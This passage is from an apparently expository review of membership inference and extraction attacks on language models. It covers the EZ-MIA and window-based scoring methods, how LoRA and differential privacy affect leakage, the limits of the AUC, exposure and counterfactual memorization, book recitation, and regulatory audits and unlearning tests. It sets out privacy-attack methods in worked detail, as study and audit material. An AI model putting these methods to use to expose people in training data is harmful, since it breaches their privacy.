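| Differential privacy (budget 8) | 3.73 | 0.17 |

The penalty and differential privacy both reduced the normalized AUC to a level that chance could explain. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the loss from 3.9 to about 3.5 nats. Differential privacy lost more than half of this improvement, while the penalty lost much less. On 20 clinical cases with a 1-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised the loss more than before, from 2.28 to 2.92 nats, when it brought the normalized AUC down to 0.24. Differential privacy reached 0.18 at a loss of 3.93 nats.

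Unlike differential privacy, the penalty has no formal guarantee, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who knows about it and trains models to get around it. It also sets aside half of the data for the reference model. Even so, it usually balanced loss and memorization better than the other defences did with all of the data.

### Scoring the tokens the model gets wrong

The loss gives every token the same weight. Ilić and colleagues argue that most of the evidence comes from tokens the model fails to predict, and their attack, EZ-MIA, uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's most likely token is not the true one. At each of these, it subtracts the base model's log-probability for the true token from the fine-tuned model's:

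Error Zone score = sum of the increases / sum of the decreases

If the differences at four such positions are +0.6, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, the score is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. A high score indicates membership.

In gradient descent, a training step raises the model's score for the true token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This increase is almost zero when p is near 1, and it is 19 times as large at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.95. The model isn't trained on non-members, so their probabilities change only because of what it learns from other texts.

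In a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the score had an AUC of 0.895 on wrongly predicted tokens and 0.797 on correctly predicted ones. The choice of tokens mattered more than the formula. A simpler score, the share of wrongly predicted tokens whose probability had risen, had an AUC of 0.904.

For their main results, Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned for three epochs, kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, and tested the attack on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. They used full fine-tuning for GPT-2 and LoRA for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The rates are true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%.

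| Dataset | Model | AUC, raw loss | AUC, base model's loss subtracted | AUC, Error Zone | Rate, raw loss | Rate, Error Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText (Wikipedia) | GPT-2 | 0.725 | 0.810 | 0.984 | 4.1% | 66.3% |
| AG News | GPT-2 | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.950 | 2.0% | 39.4% |
| XSum (BBC news) | GPT-2 | 0.742 | 0.961 | 0.993 | 5.5% | 82.6% |
| WikiText | Llama 2 | 0.553 | 0.623 | 0.771 | 1.7% | 9.4% |
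| AG News | Llama 2 | 0.691 | 0.844 | 0.961 | 1.6% | 46.7% |
| XSum | Llama 2 | 0.579 | 0.799 | 0.840 | 1.9% | 17.6% |

The raw loss greatly underestimates what an attacker with the base model can find out. For GPT-2 on WikiText, a raw-loss threshold identified 4.1% of members, while the Error Zone score identified 66.3% from the same model.

Ilić and colleagues do not report a blind baseline, but they drew members and non-members from the same collections. Differences between the two groups are also unlikely to explain the highest AUCs, because the AUC on XSum was only 0.553 when they trained GPT-2 with LoRA instead.

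The Error Zone score doesn't always work well at strict thresholds. On emails from Enron, it had an AUC of 0.886 for an 8-billion-parameter model but identified only 3.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. It is also less reliable when texts vary in length. In one such test, the non-members it wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members.

### Counting votes from short windows

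Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, measured how fine-tuning changed the loss on about 10 million individual tokens. The average loss fell by 0.393 nats on members and 0.331 on non-members, so most of the improvement did not depend on membership. The largest drops, a few of which can dominate a text's average, were almost equally common in both groups. Chen and colleagues attribute them to terms that occur throughout the dataset, which the model learns whether or not it trains on a particular text.

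Their attack, WBC, limits the influence of these tokens by sliding a short window along the text and calculating the share of positions where the fine-tuned model's total loss in the window is lower than the base model's. It does this for ten window lengths from 2 to 40 tokens and averages the results.

Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss on a member's six tokens by 0.3, 0.2, −0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 nats, and on a non-member's six tokens by −0.2, −0.2, 0.1, 3.0, −0.3 and −0.2 nats, where negative values mean the loss rose. The non-member has the larger average improvement, 0.37 nats against 0.17, because of a single token. If each overlapping two-token window whose average loss fell counts as one vote for membership, the member gets five votes out of five and the non-member gets two.

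The table shows results for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for three epochs on 10,000 texts. Another language model wrote the texts, which come from three parts of a collection called Cosmopedia. The middle attack divides the fine-tuned model's average loss by the base model's.

| Dataset | AUC, raw loss | AUC, ratio to base | AUC, windows | Rate at 1%, raw loss | Rate at 1%, ratio to base | Rate at 1%, windows |
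|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.7% | 3.7% | 14.6% |
| Stanford | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 2.3% | 8.0% | 19.4% |
| Stories | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 2.0% | 9.1% | 16.0% |

A bag-of-words classifier had AUCs between 0.498 and 0.502 on these datasets, so the members and non-members appear well matched. On the Khan Academy texts, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.70 when Chen and colleagues used the size of the differences instead of votes. The AUC also fell with shorter texts, to 0.61 at 64 tokens.

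In the WBC study, Chen and colleagues found the clearest difference between members and non-members among tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts worse than the base model does. Fine-tuning had raised the loss on these tokens in both groups, but less for members. This fits the EZ-MIA finding that wrongly predicted tokens provide the most evidence of membership. Neither study tested the other's attack, so we don't know which is stronger.

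The two studies also got very different results for GPT-2. WBC had an AUC of 0.505 on the Khan Academy texts, while even the raw loss had an AUC above 0.7 in Ilić and colleagues' tests. Both studies trained on 10,000 texts, but Chen and colleagues' texts were at least four times as long. A result for one model and dataset therefore does not reliably predict the result for another.

### LoRA and differential privacy against stronger attacks

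Ilić and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on the same models, using XSum. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the Error Zone score's true-positive rate fell from 82.6% with full fine-tuning to 1.5% with LoRA for GPT-2, and from 99.0% to 17.6% for Llama 2. They conclude that the training method matters more than model size.

The comparison probably overstates how much protection LoRA gives. Both methods used the same learning rate, which was five times the rate Ustaomeroglu and colleagues chose for full fine-tuning of a similar Llama model. High learning rates increase memorization. Ilić and colleagues also do not report how well each model learned the news articles, and a model that learned less would leak less under any method.

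Chen and colleagues do report this, using perplexity. LoRA's rank determines how many parameters it adds:

| Training | AUC, windows | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.837 | 3.49 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.748 | 3.77 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.578 | 3.93 |
| Differential privacy, budget 8 | 0.751 | 3.85 |
| Differential privacy, budget 1 | 0.561 | 4.77 |

Each step towards better protection also made the model worse at predicting text. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, likewise found that higher ranks increased memorization when he fine-tuned Llama 2 on reports of drug side effects, though by less and less as the rank rose. Using LoRA to adapt the attention matrices that determine what information is passed between tokens also contributed more to memorization than adapting those that determine which tokens to attend to.

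Differential privacy limits an attack's true-positive rate to about e^ε times its false-positive rate, where ε is the privacy budget. With a budget of 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no attack can catch more than about 2.7% of members, and WBC caught 1.9%. With a budget of 8, the factor is almost 3,000, so the guarantee sets no useful limit at this false-positive rate. WBC caught 7.8%, and a better attack might catch more.

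### Choosing the checkpoint, reference and tokens

An auditor should test the checkpoint that the developer plans to release, or several if the developer has not chosen yet, because AUC can differ greatly between checkpoints. In two of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' runs on the essays, the validation losses after the first and second epochs differed by less than 0.02 nats, but memorization differed by about a factor of two. In such a case, the developer can release the checkpoint that memorized less with almost no effect on validation loss.

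To estimate what an outsider could find out, the auditor should use the exact base model as the reference. Replacing it with a smaller model from the same family lowered the Error Zone score's AUC from 0.895 to 0.789 in one test. WBC's AUC fell from 0.837 to 0.774 with a base model of half the size, and to 0.673 with one from another family. A model trained in the same way on comparable records is the better reference for measuring how much the fine-tuned model retained about particular records, beyond what it learned about their subject.

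Which tokens to score depends on what the auditor wants to protect. EZ-MIA and WBC work well for whole documents, but they can miss a memorized phone number. EZ-MIA's Error Zone score ignores the number once the model predicts every digit correctly, because no errors are left to score. With WBC, a 10-token number in a 512-token document affects only 12 of the 510 three-token windows. If the auditor knows where the sensitive details are, it is better to score only those tokens and subtract the reference model's loss.

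To measure the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, the auditor also needs several hundred comparable details that the model has not seen, which the developer must hold back before training.

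## Whether the AUC measures memorization

Some researchers compare models by the AUC of the loss-threshold attack and conclude that the model with the higher AUC memorized more. Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes (2021), in *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers*, used this comparison to test whether vocabulary size affects memorization. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), a common way to build a vocabulary, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token. More merges give a larger vocabulary and divide each text into fewer tokens.

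They used 367,388 sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset in which the second sentence either follows from the first or contradicts it. They trained small models on a random half for 100 epochs and held out the other half. They then scored each pair by the loss on its label alone ("follows" or "contradicts"). For all three types of model, the AUC rose steadily as the vocabulary grew from 611 to 18,336 tokens, and they concluded that larger vocabularies lead to more memorization.

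This differs from an attack on a pretrained model, which averages the loss over a whole text that the model may have seen only once. But the reasoning is the same in both cases:

1. The researchers chose the members at random, so members and non-members do not differ systematically before training.
2. A systematic difference in loss must therefore come from training on the members.
3. The model must have stored something about the members.
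4. A model with a higher AUC has stored more.

### What random assignment establishes

Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, treat training on a text like giving a drug in a clinical trial. Each text has two possible scores, Y(1) if the developer trains on it and Y(0) if not, and memorization is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). We observe only one of the two scores, so we cannot measure the effect on a single text from a single model. But if the developer decides whether to include each text by coin flip, the average score of members minus the average score of non-members estimates the average effect. When the score is the negative loss, this difference in averages is the generalization gap.

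Random assignment also gives the AUC a causal meaning, as the probability that Y(1) for one random text is higher than Y(0) for another. An AUC reliably above 0.5 must then come from training, but the AUC still doesn't measure how large the effect is. Because it compares two different texts, it can be close to 0.5 even when training affects nearly every text, as in the OLMo 2 experiment.

Including one text in training can also change the score of another, because one model trains on all the members together. Even and colleagues call this interference. In the OLMo 2 experiment, inserting some papers improved the model's predictions on papers it was not trained on. In SNLI, interference could instead make predictions on non-members worse. For each first sentence, people wrote one sentence that follows from it and one that contradicts it. If the "follows" pair is a member and the contradicting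 pair is held out, a model that memorizes "follows" along with the first sentence may wrongly give the same answer for the held-out pair. The same memorization then lowers the member's loss and raises the non-member's, and both changes increase the AUC.

Interference makes results from a single model less certain, but it does not invalidate the experiment. The estimates that Even and colleagues analyze are reliable if no single training text strongly affects the model's behaviour. The effect of training on these texts also depends on what else is in the training set, so an AUC describes the effect of training on them together with the rest of that set.

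If members and non-members come from different distributions, the argument already fails at the first step.

### How little the model needs to store

A reliable difference in loss shows that the model's parameters contain some information about the members, though possibly very little. A label with two possible values carries at most one bit, so the labels of all 183,694 training pairs carry at most about 184,000 bits. Some of the language models in the experiment had about 18 million parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the capacity that Morris and colleagues estimated for other small models, they could store about 66 million bits, of which the labels would take up less than 0.3%.

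Even an AUC of 1 would therefore show only that these models' confidence in the labels separates the pairs they trained on from the others, not that the models could reproduce the sentences.

### Equal gaps with different AUCs

The step from a higher AUC to more memorization is the weakest. In the normal approximation, the AUC depends on the gap divided by the spread of the losses. Three invented models show how misleading this can be:

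| Model | Gap (nats) | Standard deviation of losses (nats) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Training lowered the loss by the same amount in models A and B, but B has a much higher AUC. Training lowered the loss twice as much in model C as in B, yet C has a lower AUC than B.

Testing all models on the same texts removes one source of differences in spread, but differences between the models can also affect it. Kharitonov and colleagues repeated their experiment with translation models and scored whole sentences. A larger vocabulary changes how each sentence is split into tokens, which alone can alter the spread. The SNLI experiment mostly avoids this problem because the label is a single token at every vocabulary size.

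When the loss is computed on labels, the AUC has the same weakness as it does for image classifiers. It depends both on the share of held-out pairs that the model gets wrong and on how the loss ranks the pairs that it gets right. This ranking alone can raise the AUC, for example if the model gives members' labels a probability of 0.9999 and nonmembers' labels 0.9998.

More mistakes on held-out pairs do not explain the SNLI result well, because for two of the three types of model, accuracy on those pairs rose along with the AUC over parts of the range of vocabulary sizes. But the AUC does not show whether the models learned many more labels or became slightly more confident about labels they had already learned.

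The AUC also barely rises once the attack separates the groups almost perfectly. With a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, a gap of 0.5 nats gives an AUC of 0.9998. A gap of 5 nats can raise it by at most 0.0002.

When the attack is weak, the AUC is at best a lower bound on what the model reveals. On the inserted OLMo 2 documents, the raw loss had an AUC of 0.519. Subtracting the loss of a nearly identical reference model raised the AUC to 0.767, although the model had stored the same amount in both cases.

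### Two other tests of vocabulary size

Kharitonov and colleagues also measured memorization without the AUC. In a second experiment, they replaced the SNLI labels with random ones, so that a model could do better than 50% on the training pairs only by memorizing them. One small model labelled about 87% of the training pairs correctly with the smallest vocabulary and more than 98% with the largest. If it was right on half of the pairs it had not memorized, it had memorized about 74% of all the pairs with the smallest vocabulary and 96% with the largest.

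In a third experiment, they trained language models on 14 million questions with answers and then tested them on 4 million of those questions. Models with larger vocabularies answered more of them correctly. This is weaker evidence because they tested only questions from the training data, and a model might have answered some of these correctly even without training on them, for instance because it had trained on similar ones.

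The results went in the same direction even when the researchers held the number of parameters roughly constant. The three experiments are good evidence that larger vocabularies increased memorization in these models. The random labels are the strongest evidence, because only memorization can explain the correct answers. The AUC also indicates that the effect occurs when the model could learn a general rule instead, but it does not measure how much more the models stored.

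### Counterfactual memorization

Counterfactual memorization measures the effect of training on one particular text x:

counterfactual memorization(x) = average loss on x of models trained without x − average loss on x of models trained with x

To estimate a text's counterfactual memorization, a researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, as for LiRA. If the text's average loss is 3.2 nats per token for models trained without it and 2.9 for models trained with it, its counterfactual memorization is 0.3 nats per token.

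Ustaomeroglu and colleagues show that if each training set is a random half of the data, the average counterfactual memorization over all texts equals the expected generalization gap. In the normal approximation, the AUC therefore depends on this average divided by the spread of the losses.

The main disadvantage of this measure is that it requires training many models. It also describes the average result of a training procedure, not the particular model that a developer releases. As with a reference model trained on the other half of the data, the value is close to zero for a text with many other copies, even if every model can reproduce it. Leaving out all the copies together avoids this problem, but the researcher has to find them first.

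### The exposure score

The exposure score applies to a secret inside a text, such as a phone number. The researcher replaces the true number with other numbers (decoys), computes the model's loss on each version in the same context, and ranks them from the lowest loss to the highest:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true value)

The true number and 63 decoys make 64 candidates. If the true number ranks first, its exposure is 6 bits. If it ranks eighth, its exposure is 3 bits, and if it ranks last, 0. Someone who tried the candidates in the model's order would find the true number on the first, eighth or 64th guess, respectively.

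In the original version of exposure, the candidates are all the values a made-up secret could have. A random four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so its exposure can reach 13.3 bits. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues test more realistic secrets, using up to 63 decoys of the same type from the same collection. Scores are comparable only if the number and type of decoys are the same.

Since all candidates appear in the same context, the difficulty of the surrounding text doesn't affect their ranking. But a common name may rank above rare ones in any model, so the researcher still needs to compare against secrets the model has not seen. Even with 64 equally plausible candidates, the average exposure would be about 1.4 bits for a model that has memorized nothing, because the true value sometimes ranks high by luck. Like the AUC, exposure has a maximum. Two secrets that each rank first among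 64 candidates both have an exposure of 6 bits, even if the model gives one a probability of 2% and the other 99%.

### Extraction and its baseline

To test extraction, researchers usually split a training text into a prefix and a suffix, prompt the model with the prefix, and check whether it generates the suffix word for word. In the simplest version, the model always picks the most likely next token, so the result for each text is yes or no.

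*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2025) replaces this with a probability. If the model draws each token at random from its own distribution, the probability of generating a suffix of k tokens is

p = e^(−k × average loss on the suffix)

The number of attempts needed to generate it at least once with probability q is

n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

With an average loss of 0.1 nats on a 50-token suffix, p is 0.7%, and about 340 attempts give a 90% chance of success.

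The share of training texts that researchers can extract from a model depends partly on how they run the test. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that this share grows with the size of the model, the number of copies in the training data and the length of the prompt. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, estimate that around 90% of partially memorized training texts remain unexplored because researchers always take the model's most likely next token. Tests that count only exact copies also miss a lot of memorized text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, argue that near-copies carry similar privacy and copyright risks.

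However, generating a training text does not always prove memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied an earlier method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence. With Llama 2, they found a prompt that produced the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. They also found one for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training. Finding a prompt for the Gretzky line is therefore no evidence that the model had memorized it.

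They propose comparing every candidate with similar texts that were not in the training data. For N such control texts, they compute

p-value = (1 + number of controls at least as easy to generate as the candidate) / (N + 1)

They call a candidate memorized only if this value is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance. OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next 10 tokens of 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages in its training data and 1.84% of those outside it, so about 24% of the apparent extractions could be false positives.

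In any membership test, the non-member texts have to match the member texts. The suggested comparison of Wikipedia entries from before and after the training cutoff risks the same problem as WikiMIA, where a test may detect a text's date rather than its membership.

This form of extraction test is very close to a loss-threshold attack. The probability of generating a suffix of fixed length depends only on its average loss, so the test flags suffixes whose loss is below a threshold set on known non-members. The main difference from the AUC is that the test uses one strict threshold instead of averaging over all thresholds.

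The same study shows that a model can memorize text that nobody could extract in practice. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues calibrated a probability threshold for each book by comparing it with a matched document from outside the training data. The thresholds for 50-token suffixes ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, or average losses of 1.24 to 0.97 nats per token. A suffix with an average loss of 0.9 nats per token would pass all these thresholds, but its probability is only about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for passages that pass the calibrated test and that the model will almost certainly generate within a realistic number of attempts.

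Morris and colleagues found another reason to use unseen texts as a baseline. They trained small models on deduplicated web text and tried to extract 64-token sequences from their first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it levelled off at almost exactly the rate for unseen sequences, so the remaining successes came from generalization.

### Capacity and the prediction for membership inference

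Morris and colleagues measure memorization in bits. A model that gives a text a probability of p can be used to compress the text to about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions mean shorter files. They define unintended memorization as the number of bits the target model saves compared with a reference model that represents the general patterns of such text:

unintended memorization(x) = max(0, log₂ p_target(x) − log₂ p_reference(x))

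If a text of 100 tokens has a loss of 3.5 nats per token under the reference model and 3.2 under the target model, its total loss is 30 nats, or about 43 bits, lower under the target model.

The sum of these savings over a training set is the total amount the model has memorized about it. A model's capacity is the highest total it reaches on any dataset. The capacity experiment used random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string contains 704 bits, so at 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can store about 5,000 strings completely. Doubling the precision of the parameters raised the estimate only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

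They then used capacity to predict the loss-threshold attack's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, by fitting an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0.5 as the data grows. F1 is not interchangeable with the AUC. If half the texts are members, an attacker who flags every text gets an F1 score of 0.67 without distinguishing members from non-members.

To check the curve, they trained larger models on the amounts of data that should give certain scores:

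| Parameters | Training sequences | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion | 19 million | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.6 billion | 77 million | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.6 billion | 171 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The predictions are accurate at both ends of the curve but off by up to nine percentage points in the middle, where it is steepest. If these sequences had 64 tokens, as in the other experiments on text, the attack performed close to chance at about seven tokens per parameter. Developers now train models on a hundred or more tokens per parameter, and Morris and colleagues conclude that loss-based membership inference cannot reach statistical significance on such models.

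The prediction is a little too strong, because the AUC of 0.519 on OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter, was about three standard errors above chance. The documents in that test were often much longer than 64 tokens and came from the last stage of pretraining, which probably made them easier to detect. But the attack was useless for identifying individual documents, so the prediction is right for most practical purposes.

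### The same comparison with different references

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues extend their argument about references from attack scores to all these measures, which in their view differ mainly in the choice of reference:

| Measure | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the loss-threshold attack | A fixed threshold for all texts, moved through every possible value | One number for a model and a set of texts |
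| Exposure score | The same text with other values in place of the secret | Bits for each secret |
| Counterfactual memorization | Models trained without the text | Nats per token for each text |
| Extraction | Other possible continuations, or a minimum probability | Yes or no, or a probability, for each passage |
| Unintended memorization | A model of the general patterns in such text | Bits for each text |

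This view explains why the same experiment often raises several measures at once. For example, training for more epochs raises the probability of the training texts, and that probability appears in every row of the table.

But the measures can still rank texts differently, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues themselves warn that they are not interchangeable. Consider three invented texts, all of which the target model trained on:

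| Text | Loss of the target model | Loss of models trained without the text | Counterfactual memorization | Chance of generating 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standard software licence | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 37% |
| A news article | 2.90 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 10⁻⁶³ |
| An unusual poem | 0.02 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 37% |

The licence appears in thousands of other files, so adding or removing one copy makes no difference, but the model can easily recite it. Training on the news article had a measurable effect, but nobody will ever extract it. Only the poem is highly memorized under both measures. The raw loss is about the same for the poem and the licence, and highest for the article.

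### Texts that are detectable but not extractable

Hayes and colleagues found many texts like the news article. They took the 1,000 texts that LiRA had scored highest for their 140-million-parameter model, of which 713 were members. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability that it would generate the next 50. For the easiest member to extract, that probability was about 1 in 100,000, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

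The formula for extraction shows how this is possible. Lowering the loss by 0.1 nats per token makes a 50-token suffix about 150 times as likely, which is a large effect for an attack that compares the model with others not trained on the text. But a suffix whose probability rises from 10⁻⁶⁵ to about 10⁻⁶³ is still far too unlikely to be extracted.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that membership inference and extraction capture different signals. The experiment shows that a text can be detectable without being extractable. It is weaker evidence on whether the two are correlated in general, because almost none of the texts were extractable. To test for a correlation, researchers would need a model that reproduces some of its training texts and not others.

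LiRA also corrects for how hard each text is to predict. The raw loss would pick out texts that are easy to predict, including standard licences, and more of these could probably be extracted than of the texts LiRA picks out. The loss-threshold attack's ranking may therefore agree better with extraction than LiRA's does, even though the attack is worse at detecting members.

Morris and colleagues compared whole models instead of individual texts. In every case, the F1 score of the loss-threshold attack was higher than the extraction rate, and in some cases it was 0.97 even though they could not extract any sequences.

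### Books that a model can recite

A low average can also hide texts that a model has memorized almost completely. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 17 models on text from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that some developers used for training. The average extraction rates were low for all the models they compared. They then went through individual books and measured how much of the text the model could generate in passages with at least a given probability:

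| Model | Book | Share with a probability of at least 50% | Share with a probability of at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 43.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 4.4% | 25.5% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.1% | 0.4% |
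| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

In their book study, Cooper and colleagues also prompted Llama 3.1 70B with only the first line of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. The model reproduced nearly the entire book when they used a search method that keeps several likely continuations at each step. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) similarly measures how much of the same novel appears in the text that commercial models generate.

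The loss itself would easily reveal this memorization. A 50-token passage with a probability of 1% has an average loss of 0.09 nats per token, far below that of ordinary prose. If a researcher compared passages from *Harry Potter* with passages from a similar novel that the model had never seen, the AUC would probably be close to 1. Pooling the book with thousands of others hides the memorization, just as a pooled AUC near 0.5 hid the most exposed patients in the study of medical models.

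Counterfactual memorization could also fail to detect memorization of the book. Llama 3.1 70B probably read many passages of *Harry Potter* in other copies and in quotations on websites, so removing one copy from the training data might hardly change the model's loss on those passages.

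## What the result can support in privacy audits, unlearning tests and copyright disputes

A privacy auditor, a developer deleting someone's data and a novelist suing over copyright may all run the same attack for different reasons. The auditor wants to know what an attacker could learn about the people in the training data, the developer wants to show that the model no longer carries traces of the deleted texts, and the novelist wants to prove that the training data included a particular book. The auditor and the developer can usually get both members and comparable non-members, but the novelist usually can't, and this matters more than her choice of attack.

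### Privacy audits by the developer

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes audits that a model's owner runs before release from claims that outsiders make about the finished model. In an internal audit, the owner both runs the membership game and plays the attacker. If the owner held out texts at random before training, an AUC clearly above 0.5 is sound evidence that the model reveals something about which texts it trained on.

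European data protection law uses a related but different test. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a model only if the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across countries. Its *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. National authorities decide this case by case, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. In webinar slides, the EDPB (2025) lists membership inference among the attacks that a supposedly anonymous model should resist, along with attempts to make the model regurgitate or reconstruct its training data.

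The French regulator, CNIL, turned the opinion into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). The developer first looks for warning signs, such as rare or duplicated records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and personal data in the fine-tuning set. In most cases the developer then has to test attacks, starting with the easiest. In CNIL's example, a hospital fine-tunes a language model on medical reports, and simple queries extract personal data from the pretraining set. The hospital can stop there and assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, or it can run more difficult attacks to check whether they are better protected.

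In *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?*, a chapter of its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023), the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes membership inference attacks as evidence that models can inadvertently contain personal data. It adds that the harm depends on what membership reveals. Learning that someone was in a sample of the general population matters little, but if the dataset covers people with HIV, it may be a serious breach of privacy. The ICO is now preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

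An AUC measures how well one attack detects members, which is only part of what regulators ask about. The EDPB's test also concerns whether someone could get personal data out of the model. The experiments with small GPT-2-style models showed that a text can be detectable even though nobody could extract it. Detection can still be harmful, but the auditor has to argue this from the kind of data, as in the ICO's example, because the AUC doesn't measure harm.

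### Why an AUC near 0.5 does not show that a model is safe

CNIL warns that a model that resists one attack may not resist another, even one of the same type. On the documents inserted into OLMo 2, for example, the raw loss identified only 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Banaei and colleagues identified 31.4% at the same false-positive rate by subtracting the control model's loss, adjusting for noisy tokens and setting a separate threshold for each source.

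No real attacker would have that control model, so the auditor has to decide which attacks are realistic. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the ICO tells organisations to consider the cost, time and technology that identification would require, and to disregard purely hypothetical possibilities. By this standard, an auditor of a pretrained model could reasonably give less weight to an attack that needs a nearly identical second model. When a model is fine-tuned from a public base model, an attacker can easily compare the two models' losses, so an auditor who used only the raw loss would miss an obvious risk.

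Restricting access to token probabilities makes the loss-threshold attack harder. In its audit toolkit, *Information security and integrity*, the ICO asks whether users need to see a model's confidence, and recommends limiting and monitoring their queries. But CNIL expects developers to consider people who gain access without permission, so a failed attack through the public interface is not enough to call the model itself anonymous.

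Dodd and colleagues describe membership inference as setting a limit on the success of other attacks. This makes some sense when an attacker can reconstruct a record only from models that trained on it, because the reconstruction then also reveals membership. But the best possible membership attack sets that limit, and a raw-loss threshold is much weaker. The limit also doesn't hold for text with many copies, which a model may recite whether or not one particular copy was in its training data.

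An audit can also miss exposed people if its sample is too small. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 people chosen at random from a training set that covers 10 million, and can't identify any of them as members. At the 95% confidence level, the share of exposed people could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 people. To call the risk insignificant, the auditor needs a large sample or a deliberate search for the people most at risk, such as those with unusual records.

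Few developers have the staff to build all these tests themselves. CNIL's *PANAME* describes a project in which CNIL and three French partners, including the national cybersecurity agency, are developing a shared software library for the tests.

### Unlearning tests

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of selected texts from a model without retraining it from scratch. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never trained on those texts, so its loss on them should match that of a model trained in the same way but without them.

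Suppose a fine-tuned model has an average loss of 2.7 nats on the texts to delete and 3.0 on comparable held-out texts, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups. By the earlier formula, the AUC is 0.76. A retrained model would have a loss of about 3.0 on both groups and an AUC of about 0.5. The table shows three possible results of unlearning:

| Result | Loss on deleted texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
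| Too little unlearning | 2.8 | 0.68 |
| Same as retraining | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| Too much unlearning | 3.6 | 0.08 |

Many unlearning methods raise the loss on the deleted texts, and it is easy to raise it too far. If this lowered the loss-threshold attack's AUC to 0.08, an attacker who reversed the rule and looked for unusually high losses would have an AUC of 0.92. The deleted texts would then be easier to identify than before the deletion, and the attacker would also learn that someone had asked to remove them.

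Benchmarks such as MUSE therefore judge an unlearned model by how far its AUC is from that of a retrained model. One way to express this is the relative difference:

relative difference = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

In the example, this is +52% before unlearning and −84% after too much unlearning. Comparing the unlearned model's AUC with the retrained model's is safer than aiming for 0.5. If the deleted texts are easier to predict than the held-out ones, the retrained model might have an AUC of 0.6, and a model with an AUC of 0.5 would have unlearned too much.

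An unlearned model should match the retrained model's AUC, but a match doesn't prove that unlearning worked. If unlearning left half of the texts 0.3 nats below the retrained model's loss and the other half 0.3 nats above it, the AUC could still be 0.5. The developer can detect this by comparing the two models' losses on each text, and can retrain again with another seed to see how much difference to expect by chance.

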